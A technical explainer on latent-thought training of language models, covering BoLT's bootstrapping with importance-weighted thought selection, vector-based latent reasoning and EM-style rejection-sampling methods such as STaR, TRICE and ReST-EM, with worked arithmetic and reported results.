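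Copying also happens in practice. One FineMath page explains principal component analysis, a way of summarising data with fewer variables. GPT-4o-mini's thought mentions that the first component accounts for 83% of the variation, a figure that appears only in the later passage. Nothing earlier on the page implies this figure, so a student trained on the thought practises stating a number it could not have inferred. By contrast, a thought for another page works through an integral in full before the page gives its own solution. A student can learn a method from that derivation because it follows from the question.

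In this experiment, only the instructions to GPT-4o-mini discouraged copying, because each chunk received a single thought and nothing scored it. When the student later writes its own thoughts, Ruan and colleagues choose among them with importance weights, which include each thought's prior probability. The prior is needed because a score based only on how well a thought predicts the text would rate a copy of the text as perfect.

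### Reasons the author never had

Some text has no human reasoning behind it. FineMath includes logs from a computer algebra program, which list an integral, its solution, the time taken and the number of each rule applied. GPT-4o-mini wrote reasoning for these logs too. For one log, it wrote that the solution's listed size, 118, was a sign of how complex the problem was, and that the five steps might have included substitution or integration by parts. This thought is mostly guesswork about a program that followed numbered rules, though it reads like an explanation.

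In another case, the inferred thought contains a false explanation. An article says that water spirals down a drain because of random currents, and that the Earth's rotation has nothing to do with it. A reader then asks in a comment why, in that case, the water always turns the same way. The inferred thought is that the water does always turn the same way, because of the Coriolis effect, the deflection caused by the Earth's rotation, which the article had just ruled out.

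This thought could still be useful for prediction, because the commenter probably did believe that drains always turn the same way, and someone with that belief is more likely to ask the question. A thought can therefore be a fair guess at what an author had in mind and still be false. But the training text presents it to the student as background knowledge, with nothing to indicate that the claim belongs to a confused reader.

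Good prediction also doesn't show that a thought matches what the author had in mind. Alemi and colleagues demonstrated this in a small experiment, using noisy data generated from a known hidden variable with two values, one occurring 70% of the time. A model trained on the evidence lower bound reproduced the distribution of the data almost perfectly, but its own hidden variable carried practically no information about the data. They then trained the same model to make its hidden variable carry as much information as the true one did, and it recovered the two groups. That required knowing the right amount in advance, which nobody knows for human thought and writing. Ruan and colleagues treat GPT-4o-mini's thoughts as a stand-in for human ones, but their test scores measure only whether the thoughts are useful for training.

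### Vectors instead of words

A latent thought can be a set of vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of words. In *Scalable Language Models with Posterior Inference of Latent Thought Vectors*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give these vectors a simple bell-curve prior, and the model uses them to predict each token. To infer the vectors for a text, they start from a guess and adjust it in about 16 small steps, each meant to raise the evidence lower bound. They then update the model slightly and move on to other texts. The model has the same form, p(z) · p(x | z), and each batch gets an approximate E-step and M-step. When they instead trained a separate network to infer the vectors in one go, the vectors had little effect on the model's predictions, which is the opposite failure to copying.

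Reasoning in vectors has two advantages over reasoning in tokens. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that a token from a vocabulary of 32,768 can carry at most 15 bits, while a vector of several hundred numbers can carry many more. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) shows that reasoning in a continuous space also allows more efficient parallel computation than writing a chain of thought one token at a time.

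The practical gain is mainly speed. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) compress written reasoning into a few vectors and train a model to generate such vectors from a question. Their method reaches 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning in a quarter of the time. Preserving more detail lowered accuracy. With 32 vectors instead of 8, the share of written chains that could be reconstructed exactly rose from 96.8% to 99.4%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 47.1% to 25.4%. This resembles the problem with copied thoughts, because the model sees only the question but must generate every detail that the vectors preserve.

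Methods that represent thoughts as vectors still depend on written reasoning. *ReGuLaR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier methods of this kind were often much less accurate than written chains of reasoning, and attributes this to a lack of guidance during training. Its own method takes that guidance from images of written reasoning. Words also have an advantage when a model is to learn from its own thoughts, because the same network that reads and writes the text can produce the thoughts and calculate their probability.

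Written thoughts are also easier to check than vectors. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (2026) warns that replacing written reasoning with vectors can make a model harder to inspect and monitor. Anyone who reads GPT-4o-mini's thoughts can find the unexplained 83% and the Coriolis effect. Ouali and colleagues can translate their vectors back into written steps, but the translation is not always faithful. With 8 vectors, the translated steps reached the right answer 53.2% of the time, while the model itself did so 47.1% of the time.

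## Bootstrapping Latent Thoughts: the algorithm and its results

A student trained on GPT-4o-mini's thoughts can learn only what GPT-4o-mini can put into them. Ruan and colleagues wanted a method without this limit, because the strongest models have no better teacher. In their method, Bootstrapping Latent Thoughts (BoLT), the model writes the thoughts for its own training text in an EM loop. They use GPT-4o-mini only at the start.

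Repeatedly sampling one thought for each chunk of text and training on it might not improve the model, so BoLT adds a selection step. The model samples several thoughts for each chunk, and BoLT uses the model's own probabilities to select one for the training data.

### One round, step by step

BoLT begins with a base model that has never seen a latent thought. The warm start trains it on a small corpus with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, so that it learns both the prior and the posterior mode. Each round then has five steps:

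1. Split every document into chunks, as in the teacher experiment.
2. Sample K thoughts for the chunk in posterior mode. The main experiments use K = 4.
3. Give each thought an importance weight, w = p(z, x) / q(z | x). The top of the fraction is the probability of thought and chunk together in prior mode. The bottom is the probability with which posterior mode produced the thought.
4. Draw one of the K thoughts at random, with chances proportional to their weights, and discard the rest.
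5. Train a model on the text and the chosen thoughts, in the same format as the warm start.

The first four steps are the E-step and the last is the M-step. Training on thoughts that follow their chunks teaches the model, in posterior mode, to directly write the kind of thought that had to be selected in the previous round. The next round can then select from better candidates.

### Choosing one thought out of four

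Suppose the model samples four thoughts for a chunk, with the probabilities below. Real thoughts have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Thought | Prior | Probability of the text given the thought | Joint probability | Sampling probability | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 56% |
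| 3 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 19% |

The model is most likely to write thought 3, but that thought explains little of the text and is very unlikely to be selected. Thought 4 predicts the text best, but its low prior makes it less likely to be selected. Thoughts 1 and 2 have the same joint probability, so the model's exact posterior would choose them equally often. In posterior mode, the model writes thought 1 two and a half times as often as thought 2, and dividing by the sampling probability corrects for this.

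The division also makes copies of the text less likely to be drawn. Suppose that, for the sentence in the earlier coding example, which has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, the model's thought is a word-for-word copy half the time and otherwise a real derivation in one of 2¹⁴ equally good wordings. The copy has a joint probability of 2⁻¹⁰ and a sampling probability of 2⁻¹, so its weight is 2⁻⁹. Any one wording of the derivation has a joint probability of 2⁻²² and a sampling probability of 2⁻¹⁵, so its weight is 2⁻⁷, which makes it four times as likely to be drawn as the copy. On joint probability alone, the copy would be 4,096 times as likely to be drawn as that wording.

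With real thoughts, the draw is probably less even than in the table. A thought can run to several hundred tokens, and small differences per token multiply. If one thought has an average advantage of 2% per token over another, its weight after 400 tokens is more than 2,700 times as large. When weights differ this much, the draw nearly always picks the thought with the highest weight.

### Why more samples help

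The average weight over all possible thoughts, counting each as often as the model samples it, is the probability of the text:

Σ_z q(z | x) · p(z, x) / q(z | x) = Σ_z p(z, x) = p(x)

The mean of K sampled weights is therefore an unbiased estimate of p(x). Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, used this to define a family of lower bounds:

L_K = E[log((w₁ + … + w_K) / K)]

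With one sample, L₁ is the ordinary evidence lower bound. Burda and colleagues proved that the bound never gets looser as K grows. Their proof repeats the argument that the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. For example, the mean of the logarithms of the four weights in the table is −2.38. If we first average the weights in pairs, the mean of the logarithms over all six pairs is −2.11. The logarithm of the mean of all four weights is −2.00. These are estimates from one set of samples, but the same ordering holds for every set, so it also holds for the bounds.

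*Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (2018) attributes the remaining gap to variation in the estimate of p(x). Very low estimates widen the gap most because their logarithms are so negative, and averaging more weights makes such estimates rarer.

BoLT trains on one selected thought, so it also matters which distribution that thought comes from. Call this distribution q̃. Cremer, Morris and Duvenaud (2017), in *Reinterpreting Importance-Weighted Autoencoders*, showed that its evidence lower bound is at least as high as L_K. This completes the chain on which BoLT relies:

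log p(x) ≥ ELBO(q̃) ≥ L_K ≥ ELBO(q)

A higher evidence lower bound means a smaller KL divergence from the model's posterior, so the distribution of selected thoughts, q̃, is at least as close to that posterior as the distribution of the original samples. This is why Ruan and colleagues describe selection as an improvement step. If the weights have an upper limit, q̃ approaches the posterior as K grows.

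The two-thought example shows how quickly this can happen. The exact posterior gives thought A a probability of 0.43, but suppose posterior mode samples A only 10% of the time.

| Thoughts sampled (K) | Chance that the selected thought is A | Bound L_K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −1.13 |
| 2 | 17% | −1.06 |
| 4 | 25% | −0.99 |
| 8 | 32% | −0.94 |
| Unlimited | 43% | −0.87 |

Progress is slow because selection cannot choose a thought the model did not sample. With K = 4, two sets in three contain no A. Repeated rounds help by making A more likely to be sampled. If posterior mode learned to imitate the selected thoughts exactly, and the model's other probabilities stayed the same, A's share would rise from 10% to 25% after one round, 37% after two and 41% after three.

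At 43% the improvement stops. When q is the model's exact posterior, every weight is the same:

w = p(z, x) / p(z | x) = p(x)

All the weights in the example would be 0.42. The draw would then pick uniformly among thoughts that already come from the right distribution, so sampling 100 of them would be no better than sampling one. *Hierarchical Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2019) notes that this is also the only case in which L_K equals log p(x) for any finite K. Selection therefore helps only when the way the model writes thoughts differs from the way it scores them.

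Burda and colleagues tested the weights on a model of handwritten digits. Using 50 samples instead of one lowered its loss on unseen digits from 86.76 to 84.78. When they gave all 50 samples equal weight, the loss fell only to 86.35, so most of the gain came from the weighting.

### Where BoLT departs from exact EM

BoLT lacks the guarantee of exact EM. Four samples give only an approximate posterior, as the table shows. One version of BoLT restarts every round from the base model, and the other changes the text between rounds.

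BoLT also lacks a single objective for its two modes. Training on thoughts placed before their chunks raises the evidence lower bound for the selected thoughts, while training on thoughts placed after their chunks makes posterior mode imitate the selection. Wake-sleep has a similar weakness. Burda and colleagues note that even in a later, reweighted version, the training of the recognition network does not appear to be related to L_K.

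Theory therefore gives a reason to prefer the selected thoughts within a round, but it does not guarantee that the next model will be better, so Ruan and colleagues had to test whether it was.

### Four rounds on the same text

The first experiment again used TinyLlama, with a fixed corpus of 1.92 billion tokens of human text from FineMath. The warm start used a separate 240 million tokens, for which GPT-4o-mini wrote about 550 million tokens of thoughts. In each round, the latest model wrote about 2.4 tokens of thought for every token of text. A fresh copy of the original TinyLlama then trained on the text and thoughts for two passes, or about 13 billion tokens in total.

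Starting again from TinyLlama each round is wasteful, but it isolates the effect of the thoughts, because the models from different rounds have the same starting point, human text and number of passes.

Small models give noisy test scores, so Ruan and colleagues trained five models per round with different random seeds. They tested each model on MATH and GSM8K few-shot, with a few worked examples in the prompt, and again after fine-tuning it on each benchmark's training problems, with reasoning in the same style as the warm-start thoughts. They also measured L₄ on 1,000 unseen FineMath documents.

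| Measure | Change over the rounds |
|---|---|
| L₄ on unseen mathematical text | Improves through round 4 |
| Loss on unseen mathematical text, without thoughts | Improves through round 4 |
| MATH, few-shot | Improves through round 3, then levels off |
| MATH, after fine-tuning | Improves through round 4 |
| GSM8K, few-shot | Falls |
| GSM8K, after fine-tuning | Clear gain in round 2, then levels off |

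Ruan and colleagues plot these results without printing a value for each round, so the direction of each trend is clearer than its size. For the main comparison, they plot the best score each run reached during training, which slightly overstates every model's performance. The full training curves are noisier but rank the models similarly.

L₄ can rise because the model assigns more probability to the text or because posterior mode has moved closer to the model's own posterior. The second change alone would make the model more consistent but no better at predicting text. The loss without thoughts is a useful check because it doesn't involve posterior mode, and it also improved. However, as Ruan and colleagues point out, this loss is measured in a format that differs from the model's training data.

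The difference between the two MATH results may come from the test. A few-shot score depends partly on how well a model picks up a pattern from its prompt, and an answer counts only if it is completely right, so small gains may not show. Fine-tuning reduces the reliance on picking up a pattern from the prompt, and Ruan and colleagues also averaged the fine-tuned results over 15 combinations of training and fine-tuning runs. The fourth round therefore probably did bring a further gain in mathematics.

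Two comparison models trained on the same FineMath text without thoughts. One made two passes over it, like the BoLT models. The other trained on as many tokens as a BoLT model, which took about 3.4 times as many passes. Both did clearly worse than the BoLT models on MATH, with and without fine-tuning. This suggests that adding self-written thoughts is a better use of training time than repeating the text. But neither comparison model trained on additional human text, so the experiment doesn't show whether self-written thoughts can replace such text, as GPT-4o-mini's thoughts did in the earlier experiment.

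The second comparison also matches only the computation used in one training run. With K = 4, each round samples about 18 billion tokens of thoughts and keeps 4.6 billion. Sampling a token takes less computation than training on one, but the total is still large, and a fourth-round model also depends on three earlier rounds of sampling and training. Ruan and colleagues argue that sampling is easier to accommodate because it can run on scattered, mismatched machines, while training needs closely connected ones. Their code splits the sampling into more than 200 separate jobs by default, according to its instructions, which are copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Reasoning to Learn by Bootstrapping Latent Thoughts* (2025).

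The gains on MATH in round 3, and after fine-tuning in round 4, are the best evidence that better thoughts produce a model that generates better thoughts. Round 2 is weaker evidence, because its thoughts may have been better simply because the model that generated them had trained on more human mathematics. That model, the round-1 model, had trained on 1.92 billion tokens of mathematical text, whereas the warm-start model, which generated the thoughts for round 1, had trained on 240 million. This explanation does not apply from round 3 onwards, since the models that generated the thoughts for rounds 2, 3 and 4 had all trained on the same human text.

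### How the thoughts changed

One FineMath page contains a problem about finding the price of a dryer when a washer and dryer cost 659 dollars together and the washer costs 91 dollars less than the dryer. In its first-round thought, the model treated the washer as the more expensive appliance and subtracted 91 from 659 incorrectly, arriving at 380. In the second round, it set up the right equation and found 284, but gave this as the dryer's price instead of the washer's, and included a stray remark about "shoes and utensils". In the fourth round, it reached the correct answer of 375 dollars for the dryer and 284 for the washer.

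Ruan and colleagues chose this example to illustrate improvement, but other thoughts they print still contain errors. In an example from a page about percentages, someone cuts four feet from a 12-foot board. The model's thought subtracts four from 12, treats the remaining eight feet as the decrease, and answers 66%. The page gives the answer as 33.3%, but not until the next chunk. BoLT weighed the thought by comparing it with a chunk that ended just before this answer, so nothing in the text contradicted the mistake. The thought for the next chunk was written with access to the answer and gets the calculation right.

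Selection can detect an error only if the error makes the chunk less probable. In the board example, longer chunks would have helped, but each thought would then have had to explain more text. Ruan and colleagues list chunk size among the choices they did not explore.

### Sampling one, two, four or eight thoughts

To test the selection step, Ruan and colleagues repeated the first round with K = 1, 2, 4 and 8 and trained three models for each setting. All the models trained on one thought per chunk, so a higher K gave them better-chosen thoughts but no more of them. K = 1 is the right baseline because it involves no selection and is equivalent to picking one of eight thoughts at random.

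Both L₄ and few-shot accuracy on MATH improved with each increase in K. The gains also held on GSM8K and with different worked examples in the prompt. These results agree with the theory and are direct evidence that the weights select thoughts that are more useful for training.

Doubling K doubles the amount of sampling, and the theory predicts smaller gains each time as q̃ approaches the posterior. The experiment stopped at K = 8, so it doesn't show when more sampling stops being worthwhile. It also covered only the first round. The theory suggests that selection should matter less in later rounds if posterior mode catches up with the model's posterior. A loop without selection might also improve for several rounds, because even unselected thoughts come from a model that has just been trained on more mathematics. Running all four rounds with K = 1 would have settled this.

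### New text in every round

A developer with more text available would not normally keep retraining on the same corpus. In the second experiment, Ruan and colleagues gave the model new FineMath text in each of four rounds, with 960 million tokens in the first two, 1.92 billion in the third and 3.84 billion in the fourth. Each round continued training the model from the previous round.

Continued training can make a model forget what it learned earlier. To reduce this risk, training used a low, constant learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, for most of each round. Over the last 15% of the round the rate fell to zero, which usually improves a model, and the resulting model was used for testing and for writing the next thoughts. The next round of training continued from the version saved just before the learning rate began to fall.

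The model in this experiment would probably improve anyway, because it keeps training on new human text. Ruan and colleagues therefore compared BoLT with runs in which the student kept training but an earlier model continued to generate the thoughts. All the runs used the same human text and differed only in how up to date the model generating the thoughts was.

With the up-to-date writer, L₄ and the loss without thoughts improved faster as the amount of text grew, and few-shot accuracy on MATH was consistently higher. The lead on MATH widened in later rounds, although with standard worked examples it was somewhat smaller in the fourth. With three training runs per setting, chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

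This result is the more useful of the two for a developer, because it supports a simple policy of replacing the model that generates the thoughts whenever a better one is ready. But it is weaker evidence of self-improvement than the later rounds on fixed text. The newer models had been trained on billions more tokens of human-written mathematics than the frozen ones, which could explain their better thoughts even if training on self-generated thoughts had contributed nothing.

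### Falling scores on word problems

Few-shot accuracy on GSM8K fell over successive rounds on the fixed corpus, while accuracy on MATH rose. The BoLT models still did better than models trained without thoughts. GSM8K's problems need less mathematics than those in MATH but more careful reading.

Most of the failures that Ruan and colleagues show come from misreading the problem. In one problem, 54 students are to form six equal groups, but an activity needs 12 groups, and the question is how many more groups the students need. The fourth-round model took 12 as the number of students in a group, divided 54 by 12, and got two instead of six. In another, it correctly calculated six dollars of interest on a 100-dollar loan, but gave six dollars as the full repayment. Earlier models had solved these problems.

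Ruan and colleagues suggest that training on mathematical pages weakened the model's grasp of ordinary language. To test this, they measured the loss on DCLM, a collection of general web text, and the BoLT models did worse than the warm-start model. Of the two models trained without thoughts, the one that made more passes over FineMath also did worse. The damage can therefore occur without self-written thoughts, which suggests that narrow training text causes at least part of it.

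This does not fully explain why scores kept falling from one round to the next. Every round restarted from TinyLlama and used the same pages for the same number of passes, so a fourth-round model had trained on no more mathematics than a first-round model. The further decline must come from the thoughts. They may have become better suited to mathematical pages and less like ordinary language, or the loop may have amplified some tendency in the model. Ruan and colleagues mention amplified bias as a possible side effect of training on self-written text at scale. Measuring how the thoughts' language changed over the rounds could help separate these explanations.

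The decline disappeared after a modest amount of fine-tuning on GSM8K's training problems, so the model had evidently not lost the ability to solve such problems. But fine-tuning requires problems and answers from the task, and BoLT's main attraction is that it needs neither. Mixing general text into the corpus would be a natural remedy, but this experiment did not test it.

### Dependence on the teacher, the model size and the subject

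In the fixed-corpus experiment, only the warm-start model trained directly on GPT-4o-mini's thoughts. Later models trained on thoughts generated by their predecessors, so further training on GPT-4o-mini's thoughts cannot explain the improvement between rounds. The later models still inherited GPT-4o-mini's format and style, and perhaps some of its mathematics. GPT-4o-mini generated 550 million tokens for the warm start, about half as many as for the whole teacher experiment. The comparison models that trained without thoughts did not have this help, so GPT-4o-mini accounts for part of the gap between them and the BoLT models.

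It is unclear how good the warm start has to be, because Ruan and colleagues did not try warm starts from other models or with other instructions, and did not run the loop without one. Selection can only choose among the thoughts the model writes, so it can do little if the first ones are too poor. Their results show that a model can improve on what a teacher first taught it, but leave open whether the strongest models, which have no stronger teacher, could begin the process alone.

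All the main results also come from one model of 1.1 billion parameters, which was weak at mathematics. In smaller preliminary experiments, few-shot performance levelled off after the second round instead of the third. Ruan and colleagues speculate that larger models might keep improving for more rounds, but two scales are not enough to establish a trend. A model that already reasons well may also gain less from training on its own inferred thoughts.

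The formulas apply to any text, because the weights can be computed without reference answers. Ruan and colleagues chose mathematical pages because, with a small model and a limited budget, they needed text in which better reasoning would have a measurable effect. An author's unwritten steps may matter less in a news report or a recipe. Ruan and colleagues left the broader MMLU-STEM test out of the multi-round results because scores stayed below 28%, too close to chance to distinguish one round from another.

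## The same procedure when the right answer is known

BoLT needs importance weights because a thought seldom determines what an author will write next. The weighting is much simpler when the data are questions x with known correct answers y, and the latent thought z is the reasoning that connects them. A written solution normally ends by stating an answer, so the probability of y given x and z is 1 if that answer is y and 0 otherwise.

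### Why keeping correct solutions is an E-step

With a likelihood of 0 or 1, the sum over thoughts includes only the solutions that end in the right answer:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | z, x) = total probability of the solutions that reach y

This is the model's accuracy on the question when it samples. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a correct solution is its prior probability divided by that accuracy, and the posterior probability of an incorrect solution is zero. A developer who samples solutions from the question alone and discards the wrong ones therefore gets exact samples from the posterior. In BoLT's terms, the solutions come from prior mode, so the prior cancels out of the importance weight, leaving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

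Statisticians call this rejection sampling. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) derives it from the general method, which accepts each solution with a probability equal to its chance of giving the correct answer.

Suppose a model attempts the problem about consecutive squares ten times and reaches the right answer, 324, three times, twice through correct algebra and once through two mistakes that cancel out. The E-step keeps all three solutions. Solutions with correct algebra rise from a fifth of the samples to two-thirds, but they are still twice as common as the lucky one, as they were before, because both kinds of solution have a likelihood of 1.

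If training could fit every question exactly, one round would be enough for the training questions that the model had solved at least once. The new prior would contain only correct solutions to those questions, so the model would always answer them correctly. Real loops use several rounds because training can't fit every question exactly, and because a question the model hasn't solved contributes nothing until a better model solves it.

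### STaR

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known early version for language models, the Self-Taught Reasoner, and tested it on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. In each round, the model gets a few worked examples and writes one solution to every training question. The researchers keep the solutions with correct answers. For each question the model got wrong, they add the right answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model write a new solution, a step they call rationalisation. If the new solution reaches the right answer, they keep it but remove the hint before training, as if the model had solved the question unaided. They then fine-tune the original GPT-J on all the solutions they kept and use the resulting model in the next round.

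The table gives the percentage of correct answers on CommonsenseQA, which has five-option questions about everyday knowledge, and on GSM8K.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with worked examples, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-J trained on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalisation | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR | 72.5 | 10.7 |

The CommonsenseQA score nearly matched the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. On addition problems, STaR reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained without written working. With rationalisation, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in one round, and the model learned sums of several lengths at once instead of mastering each length before the next. On GSM8K, rationalisation supplied solutions for only 0.5% of the training questions and made little difference.

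STaR departs from EM by using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so gives one fixed solution per question. If the model solves one question in 90% of samples and another in 30%, the greedy solution will probably be right for the first and wrong for the second. The second question then drops out of training, even though ten samples would have contained about three correct solutions. Like the winner-take-all version of EM, this method can lose good explanations that are not the most probable. Yao and colleagues describe the result as a severe bias between questions of different difficulty.

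Zelikman and colleagues chose greedy decoding because sampling at higher temperatures led GPT-J to reach right answers through bad reasoning more often. Training on those solutions produced worse models, and in arithmetic the written working eventually became meaningless. With greedy decoding, the model solved fewer questions, but its solutions were sounder.

### Keeping the hard questions in training

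Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, proposed TRICE, which stays closer to the true posterior. It stores one solution for every question, and the first is usually written with the answer in the prompt. At each training step, the current model attempts a batch of questions without seeing the answers. If an attempt is correct, it replaces the stored solution; otherwise the old one stays. The model then trains on the stored solutions, leaving out any question that still has no correct one.

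The stored solutions form a Markov chain, a random process in which each state depends only on the one before. If the model stopped changing, their distribution would converge to the exact posterior. A question the model solves 5% of the time gets a new solution only about once in 20 attempts, so its stored solution may be out of date. The question still stays in training and counts as much as an easy one.

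TRICE also learns from wrong attempts. Each update subtracts a fraction of the change that would make the latest attempt more probable, whether that attempt was right or wrong. These subtractions average to zero, so they reduce the noise in the updates without changing their expected direction. The noise approaches zero as the model approaches perfect accuracy.

Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on Google's PaLM 2-M, using GSM8K and the 27 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. They left the model's parameters unchanged and trained only a short sequence of vectors placed before each prompt.

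| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Training on answers alone | 70.4 | 19.4 |
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6 | 77.9 |
| TRICE without learning from wrong attempts | 67.8 | 72.8 |
| TRICE | 72.8 | 74.7 |

STaR did worse on BIG-Bench Hard than training on answers alone. Most of these tasks had only 150 training questions, and STaR memorised one fixed set of solutions, which greedy decoding then reproduced in the next round. It still had no correct solution for 8% of the questions, compared with about 1% for TRICE. Phan and colleagues conclude that TRICE also outperforms rejection sampling, but rejection sampling scored higher on GSM8K in their own results. The evidence for TRICE's more elaborate sampling is therefore mixed, although both methods clearly beat greedy decoding on GSM8K.

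*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) used plain rejection sampling on a larger scale. Its method, ReST-EM, samples 32 solutions to each of 7,500 training problems from MATH, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 problems from APPS, a programming benchmark. It checks the MATH solutions against an answer key and the programs against test cases, keeps at most ten correct solutions per problem, fine-tunes the original base model on them and repeats. On MATH, accuracy rose by 5.9 points for a small PaLM 2 model and 6.3 for a large one. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points, almost all from the first round.

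Repeating the procedure helped more than sampling more solutions in the first round. On MATH, one round with three times as many solutions per problem brought the large model to 40.3%, while the second and third ordinary rounds brought it to 41.0% and 41.9%. EM predicts this, because the improved model generates better samples, but the differences are small and come from single runs.

Singh and colleagues compared restarting each round from the base model, as STaR also does, with continuing from the previous round's model. The two did about equally well on APPS, but the restarted model did much better on a programming test it had not trained for. Restarting weakens the EM guarantee, but it also keeps the model from moving further from its general training each round.

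Singh and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model on its own solutions gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning it on human-written ones, with one solution per problem for the same 5,000 or so problems. They suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it already writes.

### The same update as reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one maximises the average reward, which is simply the accuracy p. EM maximises log p. The slopes of the two are related by

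slope of p = p × slope of log p

Both methods therefore update the model in the same direction on any single question, but reinforcement learning multiplies the update by the model's current accuracy, p. A question the model solves 1% of the time gets a hundredth of the weight it would get under EM. Phan and colleagues used this to explain why STaR, which approximates the reward objective, neglects questions the model can't yet solve. Zhou and colleagues, who call the effect previously unnoticed, extended the analysis to rejection sampling and to GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same question, which changes the weight from p to √(p/(1 − p)).

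These weights can give the impression that the easiest questions dominate training. But a question that the model nearly always solves has little left to teach under any objective. Suppose one parameter sets the log-odds of solving a question. The push on that parameter is then:

| Current accuracy | EM: 1 − p | 0/1 reward: p(1 − p) | GRPO: √(p(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
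| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

EM updates the model most strongly on the hardest problems, while both forms of reinforcement learning do so on problems of medium difficulty. ReST-EM is closer to reinforcement learning than its name suggests, because it pools the correct solutions from all problems. A problem solved once in 32 attempts adds one solution to the training set, and a problem solved ten or more times adds ten. ReST-EM's largest gains on MATH were on problems that the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

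EM samples a whole training set from a fixed model, while reinforcement learning draws new samples after every few updates. Singh and colleagues preferred EM because it takes less compute for large models. If each round of EM is a single small update, the difference disappears, and training on correct solutions is reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward.

### More samples for the questions that need them

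Giving every question equal weight also makes the update noisy. With 32 attempts per question, the model produces about 29 correct solutions to a question it solves 90% of the time, but only one or two to a question it solves 5% of the time. An average over one or two solutions is a very noisy estimate of the posterior average, and with equal weights the hard questions' estimates count as much as the rest.

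Yao and colleagues reduce this noise by choosing how many solutions to sample for each question. If question i has accuracy pᵢ, a typical gradient size Gᵢ (how strongly one of its solutions would change the model) and nᵢ samples, then the variance of the update is at most

Σᵢ Gᵢ² / (pᵢ · nᵢ)

For a fixed total number of samples, this is smallest when nᵢ is proportional to Gᵢ / √pᵢ. A question solved 4% of the time should get four times as many samples as one solved 64% of the time, if their gradients are equally large. Taken literally, the formula would give almost all the samples to questions the model cannot solve, some of which have wrong answers in the answer key. Yao and colleagues therefore add a term that sharply cuts the allocation when the success rate is close to zero.

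They tested the method on two of Alibaba's Qwen models and averaged the scores over five mathematics tests. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised the score of a rejection-sampling baseline from 36.4% to 39.6% and that of GRPO from 38.1% to 40.4%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, rejection sampling stayed at 49.1% and GRPO rose from 49.1% to 49.9%. The smaller model needed between a quarter and a half as many training updates as it did without the method, but the method must first sample answers to every question to estimate how often the model gets it right. The main benefit is therefore faster training, since scores rose by more than one point only on the smaller model.

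### Showing the model the answer

Allocating samples better doesn't help if the model almost never solves a question. At a success rate of one in 1,000, a batch of 32 attempts contains a correct solution only about 3% of the time. STaR's rationalisation avoids this by sampling from a distribution q(z | x, y) that depends on the answer as well as the question. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) similarly trains a sampler to match the posterior over reasoning and uses it for the E-step.

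Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, prove that knowing the answer should help. Let s(z) be the probability that reasoning z leads to the correct answer, and let μ be its average when the model sees only the question. Conditioning on the answer multiplies the probability of each z by s(z)/μ, so the average of s rises from μ to

μ + Var(s) / μ

If half of the model's reasoning has s = 0.1 and the other half has s = 0.3, the average rises from 0.20 to 0.25. However, the proof is for the exact posterior. A model that is given the answer in its prompt will write what its training taught it to write in that situation, and Yao and colleagues point out that this is a different distribution.

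Before settling on TRICE, Phan and colleagues trained an answer-reading model, which they called a guide, and used importance weights to correct for the mismatch between it and the question-only model. A solution's weight was the product of one ratio per token, and most of these ratios were below 1, so short solutions got the highest weights and the reasoning shrank until none was left. Careful tuning prevented this, but the guide then wrote ordinary reasoning, right or wrong, and pasted in the correct answer at the end. In one run, the KL divergence between the guide and the question-only model was 0.61 over the reasoning and 42.5 over the final answer, so the guide had hardly used the answer to improve its reasoning. BoLT's weights could favour short thoughts in the same way if its two modes differed.

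Even good answer-conditioned reasoning creates a mismatch, because at test time the model must reason without the answer. Variational EM penalises KL(q || p), where q is the distribution of reasoning given both the question and the answer, and p is the distribution given the question alone. This discourages q from producing reasoning that the model would never produce without the answer. But *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the penalty doesn't make q cover everything the model is likely to produce without the answer. Some of the reasoning the model uses at test time may therefore get no training.

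Three recent methods deal with this in different ways. One of them, a variational method by Zhou and colleagues, trains the copy that sees the answer on reasoning the main model produced from the question alone, partly because the usual objective might teach the copy to leak the answer into its reasoning.

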